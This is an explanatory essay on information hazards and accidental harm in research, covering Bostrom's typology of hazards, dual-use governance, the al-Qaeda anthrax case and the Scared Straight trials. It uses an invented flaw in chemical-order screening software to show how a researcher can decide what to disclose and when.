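# Information hazards and accidental harm in research: how to recognise them and seek feedback before acting

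## What information hazards and accidental harms are

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. Accidental harm is broader, and occurs when people who meant to help leave the world worse off than it would have been without their work. Both matter most in fields where a single result or mistake can have large effects, such as biology, weapons research, computer security and artificial intelligence. A researcher can cause either without bad intent, even while doing work that colleagues would call careful.

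Suppose a university researcher is studying a program that several hundred chemical suppliers use to flag suspicious orders. She finds that one kind of order the program should stop goes through every time. The vendor could probably fix the gap, but she does not know how long that would take or whether anyone noticed it before her. Her conference deadline is three weeks away. The gap will stay open if she tells nobody, but telling everyone would alert people who want to exploit it on the same day as those who could close it. She could go to her supervisor, two colleagues, the vendor, the suppliers or a government office, and she has to decide whom to tell and in what order.

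### Bostrom's definition

In the standard definition, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) describes an information hazard as a risk created by the actual or "potential dissemination of (true) information" that may cause harm directly or enable someone to cause it.

Bostrom's definition covers only true information. False information also does harm, as when a patient believes that a carcinogenic drug is safe, but he set such cases aside because many of them are obvious. He also set aside harm that comes from the act of speaking. When a dictator orders an invasion, the damage does not come from anything the listeners learn about the world. The phrase "potential dissemination" extends the definition to information that nobody has released. This includes the notes on the researcher's laptop, since a thief might copy them or she might mention them over lunch.

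An information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm ever follows. Convergence Analysis, a research group that wrote a guide to the concept, says a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology can be an information hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. The group recommends the weaker phrase "potential information hazard" when nobody has a specific reason to expect harm and a researcher merely thinks the possibility is worth bearing in mind. Without some limit like this, the term would apply to all of biology and would no longer help anyone choose between projects.

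The word "hazard" may confuse readers who come from laboratory safety, because sources define it differently. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* (2022), uses "hazard" for an object, situation or piece of information that could cause harm, and "risk" for the combination of how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Bostrom, by contrast, defines a hazard as a kind of risk. Under either definition, someone still has to estimate the danger after identifying a hazard.

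The definition doesn't specify who is harmed. Some writers use "information hazard" only for knowledge that harms the person who has it, but Convergence Analysis points out that this is a subset, and usually the less worrying one. Bostrom's examples range from film spoilers to the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. He also notes that the same information can be a hazard for one person and not for another. When the police learn where a burglar lives, for example, that is a hazard for the burglar but not for the neighbours. He sorts hazards by how the information travels and what damage it does, into many categories that include data hazards, idea hazards and attention hazards.

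Calling information a hazard does not settle whether it should be withheld. Bostrom listed the harms information can cause but declined to weigh them against its benefits. He thought that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist, because ignorance is often more dangerous. Sometimes partial information causes the harm, and the remedy is to release more.

A case from biology shows how withholding information can go wrong. In 2013 a research group reported a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. Because no antitoxin yet existed, the journal agreed to the group's request to publish without placing the toxin's genetic sequence in a public database. As Lewis, Millett and colleagues recount in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (2018), this decision also sharply cut the number of laboratories that could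 work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original findings, both on how different the sequence was and on whether the antitoxins worked. The danger was smaller than it had looked, and the restriction had made the mistake harder to find. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it does show that identifying an information hazard is not enough to justify keeping the information secret.

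### What the term leaves out

WHO's glossary defines misinformation as false information that its spreader does not intend to be harmful, and disinformation as false information that someone spreads knowingly to do harm. Correcting a falsehood helps, but making an information hazard more accurate usually makes matters worse, because a precise account of a weakness is more useful to a wrongdoer than a vague one. The researcher with the order-screening flaw therefore needs to check early on that her test is correct. If it contains an error, her announcement would be misinformation, and several hundred suppliers would spend money on a repair they did not need.

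Dangerous experiments are a separate matter from information hazards. Much of laboratory safety deals with materials, such as germs that might escape or toxins that might leak. WHO calls this work biosafety, meaning the measures that prevent unintended exposure or release. Either risk can exist without the other, since a germ can escape from a laboratory that has learned nothing new, and a document can be dangerous even if every sample stays contained. A laboratory can also lock up or destroy a sample, which is rarely possible with a file once several people have copies.

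Government rules tend to regulate experiments rather than the information they produce. In July 2026, the US government barred federal funding for life-science research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of several listed ways, if significant harm to society could result (United States Government, 2026). Purely computational research is exempt unless a foreign "entity of concern" takes part, so a computational study could produce hazardous information and still be allowed under the policy. But a banned experiment would often produce hazardous information too, and the government tells researchers to consider informational risks when they classify their own projects.

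The most common term in these fields is "dual-use", which means usable for both benefit and harm. WHO applies it to knowledge, methods, products and technologies that come from peaceful, legitimate research but that someone could use to cause harm. A narrower term, "dual-use research of concern", covers work that someone could easily misapply with little or no modification.

The term "dual-use" does little on its own to distinguish hazardous information from the rest. Lewis and colleagues point out that dual-use information is everywhere in biology, that a discovery about how a common medicine works could help someone trying to defeat it, and that alarming information can prove beneficial if it prompts people to prepare. They see no "bright lines" between a blacklist of harmful facts and a safe remainder. Practitioners also define dual-use research differently, which was among the difficulties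 discussed when WHO brought journal publishers and editors together in September 2025, according to the meeting report, *Governance of dual-use research*. WHO adds in *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) that many researchers may not recognise that their own work is dual-use.

### Accidental harm and the counterfactual

The second idea is accidental harm. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, an article by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, defines it as leaving the world worse than it would have been had you not acted. What would have happened had you not acted is called the counterfactual. In the article's example, a first-year medical student finds a seriously injured pedestrian, announces that they know first aid, and takes charge. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that someone is dealing with it and does not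 call. The student appears to be helping, but an experienced doctor would have treated the patient if the student had stayed away.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the patient has a 40% chance of full recovery with no help, 60% with the student's first aid and 90% with professional care. The student has raised the patient's chance by 20 percentage points compared with no help, but lowered it by 30 compared with the professional care the patient would otherwise have received. Only the second figure measures the student's effect, and no bystander can see it because the ambulance never came.

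80,000 Hours notes that if the ambulance in its example does not come, it may go to someone in worse condition instead. Whether the student did harm overall then depends on a second patient whom nobody at the scene knows about. Comparing against the counterfactual is the right method, but people always have to estimate the counterfactual, and they can bias the estimate in whichever direction suits them. A researcher who wants to publish, for example, will find it easy to believe that a rival was about to publish anyway.

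The organisation counts only harm that better judgement or advice might have prevented, so it excludes cases where someone made the best available decision and had bad luck. It describes six ways this harm happens, from incompetence to crowding out other people's projects, and most of them involve no dangerous knowledge. It also worries that its article will have the wrong effect, because cautious people are the most likely to act on the advice and need it least.

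Information hazards and accidental harms overlap, but some cases are only one or the other. A novice who raises public alarm about a weapon, and so draws the attention of people who want one, has created an information hazard and may well cause accidental harm. A spy who sells a blueprint creates an information hazard on purpose, so any harm that follows isn't accidental. An academic whose faulty statistics mislead others does accidental harm, but this isn't an information hazard because the information is false.

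### Why openness is the default

Scientists generally presume that they should share what they find, and neither idea replaces that presumption with secrecy. The sociologist Robert Merton included this presumption in the ethos of science in *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942). He called the norm "communism", which The Embassy of Good Science's *Mertonian norms* explains as common ownership of discoveries and a need to share them publicly. Governments have taken a similar view. The United States concluded in 1985 that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution, as Lewis and colleagues note.

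The reasons for openness are mostly practical, and UNESCO set them out in its *Recommendation on Open Science* (2021). When others can scrutinise a result, they can find its errors, which makes the evidence more reliable for people who act on it. The botulinum case shows what can happen when they cannot. Sharing data and materials also saves other groups from collecting them again and lets them do further research with the same data. Open licences allow this reuse on condition that users credit the creator. Researchers also need credit for their careers, because universities seldom grant tenure for unpublished work.

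Secrecy can also weaken public accountability, because people who control secret information often gain from keeping it secret. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets gives insiders status and power, and that openness in peacetime makes a country stronger, even militarily. His point about motives doesn't depend on the military claim. If our researcher's vendor asks her to keep quiet indefinitely "for safety", her silence also spares the vendor an embarrassing headline, and outsiders can't tell which reason mattered more.

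*The academic impact of Open Science* (Klebel, Traag and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 485 studies of open science's effects within academia. Most reported positive or mixed results, but some reported significant negative ones, especially for equity and inclusion. This is decent support for openness as the default, although a large share of the studies measure citations, which are a weak proxy for scientific quality. The review also did not set out to cover effects on society at large, so it can't be used to estimate how often openness helps someone do harm.

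UNESCO says access should be "as open as possible", and anyone who wants to withhold information has to show that the restriction is proportionate and justified. The permitted grounds include national security, privacy, human rights and the protection of endangered species. A map of where a rare orchid grows, for example, is an information hazard because it is useful to anyone who wants to dig the orchid up. UNESCO also recognises that the need for a restriction may increase or decrease over time.

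### Where a researcher can still choose

A research project passes through at least five points at which the researcher can change course, though people often picture only one, when the finished paper is ready to submit.

| Decision point | Who knows the finding | What the researcher can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the question | Nobody on the project | Choose another question, or a design that brings the benefit with less danger |
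| Running the study | The team | Stop, skip the riskiest measurement, store results more securely |
| Telling colleagues | The team and those it confides in | Choose whom to tell and how much |
| Publishing | Reviewers and editors, then any reader | Delay, leave out details, limit who receives them |
| Publicising | Anyone who comes across it | Decline to promote it, or choose what to stress |

Each row leaves fewer options than the one before, mainly because the spread of information is so hard to reverse. A researcher who withholds a result can still publish it later, but can't take it back from people who have already read it. Anyone told about a finding may also pass it on, deliberately or carelessly. Even a journal's refusal may not prevent publication, because the work can appear elsewhere, a weak point recognised by the publishers and editors who met at WHO.

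Researchers also face little pressure to publish while a project is still an idea. By the time the study is finished, a doctoral student may need it for a thesis, and the funder may require the team to make its data public. Trying to keep a finished study secret can also backfire. Lewis and colleagues observe that a loud dispute over whether a paper should appear draws attention to it and shows bad actors which approaches experts fear. They recommend making these decisions before the hazardous information exists, where possible.

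"Where possible" matters because researchers know least about what they will find when they choose a question. Lewis and colleagues concede that researchers often could not have predicted the hazard. A single check at the start is therefore not enough. WHO advises reviewing safeguards throughout a project and again after any unexpected finding. Similarly, the United States Government now requires the biologists it funds to assess a project before they apply, keep assessing it while it runs, and halt it if it may have become the kind of work the government prohibits.

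Publicising is the stage that researchers most easily forget, because the finding is already out by then. But many published papers have few readers, and a press release or popular talk can bring one of them to people who would never have searched for it. Bostrom thought it a mistake to assume that an idea in the public domain can do no further harm. The researcher with the order-screening flaw has picked her question and run her test, but nobody else knows about the flaw yet, and she can still decide not to measure how wide the gap is.

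## How true information causes harm

A leaked file, a clever suggestion and a dramatic headline can each help the same wrongdoer in a different way, so a precaution against one may not stop the others. Bostrom therefore classified information hazards twice, by how the information travels and by the harm it does.

### Six ways information travels

True information most familiarly causes harm through data hazards, in which specific details create the risk, as with the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. The person who causes harm already knows what he wants to build and has some of the means, but he lacks a measurement or a design, and publication spares him the work of finding it. Lewis and colleagues compare such details to pieces of a puzzle. A piece is more dangerous when few others are missing, and the hardest piece to discover is the most dangerous. The danger can also change over time.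 Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, who wrote a guide to sharing information about biological risks, point out that the smallpox genome went online before anyone could build an organism from a sequence. Making DNA to order has since become cheap.

With an idea hazard, a general idea may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs, without the details. Bostrom's example is using a fission reaction to make a bomb. Sometimes the crucial fact is that something can be done at all. Until someone shows this, people considering the project have to allow for the chance that it will fail however much they spend. Once someone has, they are more likely to start and less likely to give up. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (2024) therefore cautions that demonstrating a biological threat in practice, when a theoretical argument would do, may make the hazard worse.

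An attention hazard arises when someone points to an especially potent idea or piece of data and so raises the risk of harm, even though the information was already public.

People also learn by imitation, often without noticing. A template hazard is the risk created by presenting something others can copy, such as a firm's way of organising its work or a person's conduct. Crawford and colleagues mention an amateur biologist who injected himself with an agent meant to increase muscle growth. They think he probably encouraged others to take dangerous risks, and the head of a biotechnology company later injected himself with an untested herpes treatment. The second man used a different substance, so he had no use for the first man's recipe, but he could copy the decision to skip testing.

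A signalling hazard arises because people draw conclusions about speakers from the topics they choose. If a topic attracts cranks, a serious academic who takes it up may look like one. This is unfair to the academic, and Bostrom describes how society loses too. Able researchers avoid the topic, or study it with needless formalism and expensive equipment because cranks find these hard to mimic, and important questions go unanswered. Governments can also reveal their views through what they discuss. According to Lewis and colleagues, when Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan learned that those powers thought the weapons useful, and this inspired its own programme. Bostrom's modes overlap, so the Japanese case would fit equally well under attention hazards.

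The last mode is the evocation hazard, in which a vivid account triggers mental processes that a dry account of the same facts would not. A recovering alcoholic might read a wine's chemical analysis without difficulty but relapse after reading a loving description of its taste.

### How a warning can help an attacker

Attention hazards arise when drawing attention to public information helps an adversary choose a way to do harm. Bostrom argues that an adversary must otherwise search through countless possibilities, and finding out which would work takes time and money. These hazards are easy to dismiss because keeping quiet about information that is already public seems pointless.

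Suppose a group has 200 options, only one of which would work for it, and can investigate five a year (the numbers are invented). If it takes them in random order, it will need about 20 years on average to find the right one. Then a respected expert publishes a list of the ten gravest threats, which contains no technical facts but includes the right option. If the group starts with those ten, the average falls to about one year.

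Attackers and defenders both want to know which weaknesses are worst, since neither can deal with all of them. The more accurately a warning identifies these weaknesses, the more it helps both sides. An inaccurate list would lead an attacking group to waste two years, and even if the group picks the right option, someone still has to carry it out. In an example from ordinary crime, *We summarized the top info hazard articles*, a forum post, observes that poisoning capsules of the painkiller Tylenol had been feasible for a long time, but started happening all at once when it was publicised.

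In a more serious case, Lewis and colleagues state that American concern about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to begin its own programme. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna set out unusually direct evidence for this in the Combating Terrorism Center's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul that the seller claimed came from the office of Muhammad Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief. One file was a message to Atef, dated 15 April 1999, from Ayman al-Zawahiri, the group's second-in-command, who had been reading a book about biological weapons. Zawahiri wrote that, despite the extreme danger of these weapons, his side had become aware of them only when "the enemy drew our attention to them by repeatedly expressing concerns" that they were simple to produce. The two men started the programme the following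 month.

A private message from the time, in which a leader explains where his interest came from, is better evidence than we have for most claims about terrorists' motives. There is some doubt about who wrote the memo, which Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files* described as "apparently" Zawahiri's. The larger problem is that some writers have inferred too much from it. Milton Leitenberg, a critic of American spending on biodefence, argues in *Assessing the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2009) that overheated discussion in the United States "provoked" al-Qaeda's efforts, and that scaremongering would deserve much of the blame for any future attack.

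Al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction predated the message. The structure it adopted in the early 1990s included a committee for such weapons, and in 1998 Osama bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. Another Combating Terrorism Center article reports that members "escalated" their chemical and biological work after moving to Afghanistan in 1996, which suggests the work had already begun. The interest also has rival explanations. Former CIA director George Tenet traced it to 1995, when the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway. The Belfer Center suggests that anthrax was probably a substitute for a nuclear bomb, which al-Qaeda doubted it could get.

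Zawahiri did not name a particular warning, either. Pita and Gunaratna suggest it was a television appearance in November 1997 by William Cohen, then US defence secretary. Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. If that was the source, the bag of sugar was an evocation hazard as well. The evidence for the connection is thin. It consists of a photograph of Cohen with the bag, allegedly found in Afghanistan.

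Public warnings probably steered al-Qaeda, which already wanted terrible weapons, towards biological ones. But its programme had a budget of $2,000 to $4,000, never obtained a strain that could cause disease, and lost its laboratory after the American-led invasion. Leitenberg complains that officials had spread misleading claims about how simple such weapons are to prepare, and Zawahiri had picked out their supposed simplicity. The part of the warnings that seems to have mattered most was therefore arguably misinformation rather than an information hazard. A more accurate warning might have led the group to a weapon it was able to make.

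Trying to conceal information can also draw attention to it. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the information is valuable and study it harder. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues add that a public fight over a paper can reward researchers who want notoriety or citations. In each case the attempt backfires because people can see it. A speaker who announces that a certain result is too dangerous to describe draws the audience's attention to it. Quietly leaving the result out of the talk avoids this.

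### What the harm can be

Bostrom's second classification has six groups, and only one of them, adversarial risks, covers an attacker looking for a weapon. This group includes enemy hazards, in which information makes an actual or potential enemy stronger. A country's own research can create an enemy hazard because discoveries leak, and Bostrom uses this to argue that a country far ahead in military technology may be better off slowing down. Suppose its lead can't exceed about one generation of weapons, because each time it introduces a new generation, its rival soon acquires the previous one. Faster research then doesn't widen the gap, and both countries get more destructive weapons sooner.

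In a competitiveness hazard, information helps a rival get ahead, even one who isn't hostile, as when another applicant for a job knows more. An intellectual property hazard is a competitiveness hazard in which a firm loses its secrets. Information can also endanger the person who holds it, which Bostrom calls a knowing-too-much hazard. After Stalin's wife apparently killed herself in 1932, officials attributed her death to appendicitis. Two doctors who had declined to sign the false certificate were later executed after a trial that was allegedly about something else. The remaining adversarial type is the commitment hazard, in which learning something makes it harder to commit credibly to a course of action.

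Information can harm social organisation and markets even without an adversary. Many norms depend on what people expect of each other, and a norm hazard is a risk that information will change those expectations for the worse. An accurate survey showing that most scientists in a field cut corners might persuade the honest minority that they should too. Bostrom thinks a norm hazard may also be the strongest argument for uncompromising openness, because making exceptions when convenient could weaken the norm of truthful reporting.

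He discusses information cascades under the same heading. Drivers on their way to a music festival reach a fork where vandals have damaged the signs. Each driver vaguely remembers the route and has a two-thirds chance of being right. The first two cars take the north road. The third driver remembers the south road, but two memories outweigh one, so he follows them, and so does everyone behind him. There is a one-in-nine chance (1/3 × 1/3) that the first two drivers are both wrong, in which case every car gets lost. In thick fog, the drivers couldn't see the car ahead and would rely on their own memories, so about two-thirds would arrive. A researcher could produce the same effect by asking ten colleagues whether a finding is dangerous and telling each one what the earlier ones answered.

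An information asymmetry hazard is the risk of harm to a market when one side knows more than the other. If genetic tests tell people their risk of disease and privacy law keeps the results from insurers, people at high risk will buy more cover, premiums will rise and healthier customers will leave. In the extreme case the market collapses, although Bostrom concedes that genes explain too little of people's health for this to be realistic. The same group includes unveiling hazards and recognition hazards, which affect arrangements that depend on shared ignorance or polite pretence.

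The third group covers irrationality and error. In a biasing hazard, true information leads people further from the truth. In one experiment, people who saw a high number come up on a wheel of fortune gave higher estimates of how many countries Africa has. Scientists already guard against this kind of harm with deliberate ignorance, as in double-blind drug trials. An information-burying hazard makes useful material harder to find. Some lawyers exploit it by handing over so many documents that the other side can't find the incriminating ones before the trial. A long technical appendix could accidentally bury a safety warning in the same way. The group also includes role model hazards. For example, several studies link press coverage of prominent suicides to copycat deaths. The others are ideological, distraction and temptation, de-biasing and neuropsychological hazards.

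Risks to valued states and activities include spoilers, disappointment, embarrassment, damage to a person's outlook, and perhaps the loss of a belief that is itself part of someone's well-being. Most of these matter little in a laboratory, but embarrassment can. When the Federal Reserve began publishing detailed transcripts of its monetary policy meetings, one study found that members voiced less dissent and that the quality of debate seemed to fall. A committee reviewing a dangerous experiment might react in the same way if its meetings were recorded.

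Information systems can fail when they receive a harmful input, such as a computer virus, but they can also do damage while working as their designers intended. A research group that compiles a database about citizens may trust the present government, but a later government will inherit the records. Bostrom's table also lists artificial intelligence among the hazards from information systems.

The last group, development hazards, comes from progress itself, no matter who is competing. Physicists did much of the early work in quantum and particle physics for the joy of discovery, and that work laid the foundations for the atomic bomb. Such a hazard can build up over many papers, even if no single paper seems worth withholding. It can also change during the work. The physicist Richard Feynman thought he had been right to join the bomb project, because Hitler might have built a bomb first. But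 he believed he later failed morally by not reconsidering once it became clear that Germany could be defeated without one.

### Malicious and careless readers

Lewis and colleagues propose that biologists ask who could produce a piece of information, who could use it well, who could misuse it, and what holds each of them back. This approach is narrower than a list of types. The obstacle may be money, time, equipment or tacit knowledge (practical skill that people seldom write down). The same information can be hazardous if a rogue state has it and harmless if a would-be terrorist does.

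Whether it is safe to share a fact that is easy to discover depends on who is likely to misuse it. Sharing is fairly safe if the likely misusers are a few sophisticated groups, because they probably know the fact already or soon will. Publishing it is risky if they are numerous and unskilled, since many of them may be unable to discover it on their own.

Lewis and colleagues also consider people who mean no harm. Secrecy can make accidents more likely, because a scientist who has never heard of a danger may run into it. The Australian government faced this problem in 2001, after researchers found that an altered mouse virus killed vaccinated mice. It decided that publication was safer, largely because another group might make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it could create.

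Crawford and colleagues separate general ideas from implementation details, and malicious recipients from careless ones, which gives four combinations to check. Their examples of an idea reaching careless people include a rabbit disease that began to spread through New Zealand in 1997. Australia used the virus to control rabbits, but New Zealand's government had refused to allow its use. The authorities believe that farmers smuggled the virus in and released it. The farmers wanted fewer rabbits, and a policy of keeping information from terrorists would not have stopped them. Scientists can be careless with ideas too. A cautious researcher who mentions a project she dropped because of its dangers may inspire a more optimistic colleague to take it up.

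### One paper, several hazards

Suppose the researcher who found the order-screening flaw prepares to publish a full paper on it all at once. The table sorts the paper's parts first by Bostrom's terms and then by the kinds of people Lewis, Crawford and their colleagues consider. Both biotechnology schemes also apply to this chemical example, because they depend on what readers want and can do.

| Part of the paper | Hazard in Bostrom's terms | Who might misuse it | Remedy that fits |
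|---|---|---|---|
| Title, naming the program and announcing that it fails | Attention | Malicious people who had never considered this route | A plainer title, after the repair |
| Abstract, describing the kind of order that gets through | Idea | Malicious people skilled enough to work out the rest | A vaguer description until the repair |
| Method, explaining how she placed her test orders | Data and template | Unskilled malicious people; careless students who try the test on real suppliers | Full steps only for those fixing the flaw; a clear warning for everyone else |
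| Data, listing the suppliers that accepted the orders | Data, with enemy and embarrassment hazards as effects | Malicious people deciding where to buy | Each supplier receives its own result |
| Press release, opening with an imagined poisoning | Attention and evocation | Journalists who pass it on to malicious and careless readers alike | No release, or a dry one after the repair |

If she deletes the list of suppliers, the title and press release will still attract as much attention. Withholding the method will achieve little if the abstract already tells a skilled reader how to do it. Malicious readers should see as little of the method as possible, but careless readers need to know that the test is dangerous, and it is hard to warn them without describing it. The suppliers need the same results that would be most useful to a wrongdoer.

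### The limits of the typology

Bostrom's scheme lists harms without weighing them, so the table does not show her which row should worry her most. One of his examples is as minor as his grandfather's habit of hinting at the results of football matches that Bostrom's father hoped to watch later. A finding may also fit several rows, and Bostrom calls the line between adversarial and development hazards somewhat vague.

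The breadth of the term "information hazard" is useful in a catalogue because it brings up harms that people would otherwise miss. It is less useful when people apply the term to judge whether something should be discussed. Almost any true statement could embarrass, distract or disappoint someone, yet listeners may take the phrase as an order to stop talking. Crawford and colleagues describe how shouting "Info hazard!" ends conversations about biological risk, even when the information is already available. The person who objects can't explain why, because the reasons might be hazardous too. Crawford and colleagues worry that the discussion then moves to places with no rules, where well-meaning people unknowingly spread dangerous ideas.

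An expert quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous answers*, a collection of views on biosecurity, draws the limit more narrowly. People have to talk about these threats, the expert says, but must be very careful not to give away recipes, step-by-step descriptions or very specific ideas. This is close to Bostrom's distinction between ideas and data, except that it treats some ideas as dangerous enough to handle like data.

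The categories are more useful when the person raising an objection also has to say who would learn what, and what they could then do. If a colleague tells our researcher that a buyer turned away by one supplier could use her list to choose another, she can check whether that is true and, if it is, remove the list. She wouldn't know what to check or remove if he said only that her paper was an information hazard.

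## How research does harm without revealing anything dangerous

The researcher who found the order-screening flaw could delete every risky detail from her paper and still leave chemical suppliers less safe. Her test might be wrong, or her announcement might persuade a more capable team that somebody is already dealing with the problem. Either could do harm even if no reader had bad intentions. 80,000 Hours describes six ways to cause this kind of harm. To see how they work in research, suppose she founds a small group to test order-screening programs, work that only a handful of people do.

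### Mistakes that look like success

The most obvious cause of such harm is a mistake that someone with more skill or better judgement would have foreseen. The group might write test orders that no real criminal would place. The screening programs catch nearly all of them, the group reports that screening works, and suppliers dismiss the staff who used to check orders by hand. A detective who read the test orders might see the problem at once. The group probably wouldn't, because it doesn't know how criminals write their orders and so finds the result convincing. Criminals also have no reason to report the orders that get through.

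A researcher can also do harm by handling a correct finding badly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of Ignaz Semmelweis, who realised in 1847 that doctors could save patients by washing their hands. Infections on his unit fell sharply, but after miscommunications and quarrels his hospital demoted him and dropped the practice, and thousands of patients died over the following decades. The article blames his poor communication, but his colleagues also bear some responsibility because they could see the infection rates too.

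The article's example of a programme that backfired is Scared Straight, which researchers have tested in randomised trials. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began giving aggressive talks to visiting teenagers to frighten them away from crime. A 1979 television documentary reported that 16 of 17 delinquents had stayed out of trouble for three months after a visit, and more than 30 jurisdictions copied the programme. The film had no comparison group, so viewers couldn't tell how many of the 17 would have stayed out of trouble anyway.

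*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) reviewed nine trials that compared prison visits meant to deter crime with no programme. The trials, reported between 1967 and 1992, involved 946 young people in eight American states. In New Jersey, 41% of those who visited the prison committed new offences within six months, against 11% of those who didn't. In California, police arrested 81% of the visitors within a year and 67% of the others. Across the seven trials with data that could be combined, a visit multiplied the odds of offending by 1.68 (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 2.36). If 30 in every 100 teenagers would have offended without a visit, about 42 would offend after one.

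People close to the programmes had a much more favourable view of them. In an Illinois trial, the participants, parents and teachers who answered surveys unanimously supported the prison visits, and the prisoners were enthusiastic. Yet 17% of the visitors had further contact with the police, compared with 12% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. In California, the visitors scored better on all eight of the researcher's measures of attitude, but more of them later got into trouble. According to Petrosino and colleagues, California responded to the bad results by ending the evaluation and keeping the programme.

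The evidence of harm is less firm than the combined figure suggests. The New Jersey trial had the most extreme result and the worst randomisation, since only eight of the eleven agencies that referred teenagers assigned them correctly. Leaving that trial out lowers the odds ratio to 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11). *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency* (van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues, 2021) combined 13 studies with 1,536 participants, adding self-reported offences, longer follow-ups and some studies without random assignment. It found that the average effect on delinquency was practically zero (0.019 standard deviations in the harmful direction), while attitudes to delinquency improved by 0.46 standard deviations.

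Neither analysis found that the visits reduced crime, and neither team found a trial more recent than 1992. Nobody has explained the harmful results. The reviewers first suspected that brutal talks provoked the teenagers, but one of the worst results came from a Michigan programme that consisted only of tours. An organiser who measured attitudes, or asked everyone how the day had gone, would have had good reason to continue.

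### Damage to a field's reputation

People who know little about a field tend to judge all of it by the part they have seen. If the screening group announces a dramatic flaw that turns out not to exist, vendors may stop answering letters from any outside tester. The group is embarrassed for a week and doesn't notice that other testers are getting no replies. 80,000 Hours describes a fundraiser who approaches every likely donor with a half-thought-out idea. The donors decline and become less willing to meet anyone with a similar proposal, but the fundraiser never hears about the meetings other people couldn't get.

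Correct but unimpressive work can have a similar effect. In a small field, any paper may be the first that a talented student reads, and a dull one may put the student off the field. The article suggests that researchers in such fields might do better to focus on their best ideas, but it also warns against letting perfectionism hold back useful work.

There is some evidence that retractions harm other researchers in the same field. In *Retractions*, Azoulay, Furman and colleagues (2014) studied what happened after journals retracted more than 1,100 papers. Earlier articles on related subjects had a lasting 5% to 10% drop in citations relative to a control group. The drop was larger when the retraction involved fraud or misconduct than when it followed an honest mistake. In the 2012 version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues also report that the affected fields produced fewer new articles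 and received less funding.

Part of that decline may be useful, because scientists may be avoiding the field after learning that its foundations are weak. The study can't rule this out, but they may also be protecting their own reputations. The heavier penalty for fraud arguably fits the reputational explanation better, since an honest mistake in a shared method should cast more doubt on neighbouring work than one person's invented data.

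### A paper that held up other people's trials

A bad paper can also stop better research. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study linking hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, to heart damage in Covid-19 patients. At the time, a trial called COPCOV was starting to test whether hydroxychloroquine or its relative chloroquine could prevent the disease in health workers. As Winters and Schilling (2025) recount in *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials*, the British medicines regulator effectively shut the trial down for a month.

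*COVID-19 therapeutics*, an article on confusion during health emergencies, reports that the paper was published on 22 May and retracted on 5 June, after some of its authors could not complete an independent audit of the data. Winters and Schilling state that the dataset contained falsified data. Even so, regulators and ethics committees in more than half of the countries where COPCOV had applied kept citing the paper's safety concerns over the next two years. A smaller Iranian trial, described in *Effect of hydroxychloroquine on COVID-19 prevention in cancer patients undergoing treatment*, began recruiting but stopped less than three weeks later, after an article against the drug was published.

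The COPCOV trial enrolled 4,652 of a planned 40,000 participants. Schilling, Mukaka and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of hydroxychloroquine or chloroquine for the prevention of COVID-19 (COPCOV)*, report that 240 of 2,320 people on the drugs developed symptomatic Covid-19, against 284 of 2,332 on a placebo. That is a 15% lower risk, but the confidence interval runs from a 28% reduction to no effect. Pooling the result with similar trials suggested moderate protection. The results appeared four years into the pandemic, when they were far less useful than they would have been before vaccines.

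Other factors besides the paper contributed to the trial's failure to recruit. The drug had already become a political cause, vaccines made many health workers ineligible, and the typical country took 104 days to give the trial its first decision. William Schilling co-wrote both accounts, so he has an interest in how people explain the failure. The trial team sensibly spread the blame in a statement that the University of Oxford published at the time, calling the paper, the media coverage and the official reactions "extremely damaging".

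Unlike anyone who knowingly falsified the data, the regulators and committees probably caused harm by accident, since they were trying to protect volunteers from a drug that seemed dangerous. They could identify the volunteers they had protected from a possible heart problem, but not the people who might have avoided Covid-19 if the trial had finished sooner.

### Using up resources and fixing early choices

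A project that does some good can still make things worse by taking money or people from a better one. Suppose the screening group wins a grant and uses it to help 10 suppliers repair their systems. If the funder would otherwise have paid a team that could have helped 25, 15 fewer suppliers get help. The group's annual report will truthfully list 10 successes. Someone at the funder who read both proposals might suspect the loss, but the group can't compare its results with those of a project that never happened.

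80,000 Hours thinks this risk is greatest when the applicant is unusually persuasive or exaggerates, when donors and staff can't tell which projects are best, and when the resources would have gone to good use anyway. It matters less if the project brings in money that would not otherwise have gone to good causes. A rough remedy is to compare the project with a realistic alternative. The article's readers in international development often use GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, as their baseline.

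Early choices can also be hard to undo. For example, the group's first study might use 40 test orders chosen because they were easy to place. Other laboratories then reuse them to compare results, and vendors start adjusting their programs to catch those 40. Five years later, a high score shows little about orders outside the set, but changing the set would mean that new results could not be compared with old ones. A newcomer may find the standard odd, while the founders may take its wide use as a sign of success.

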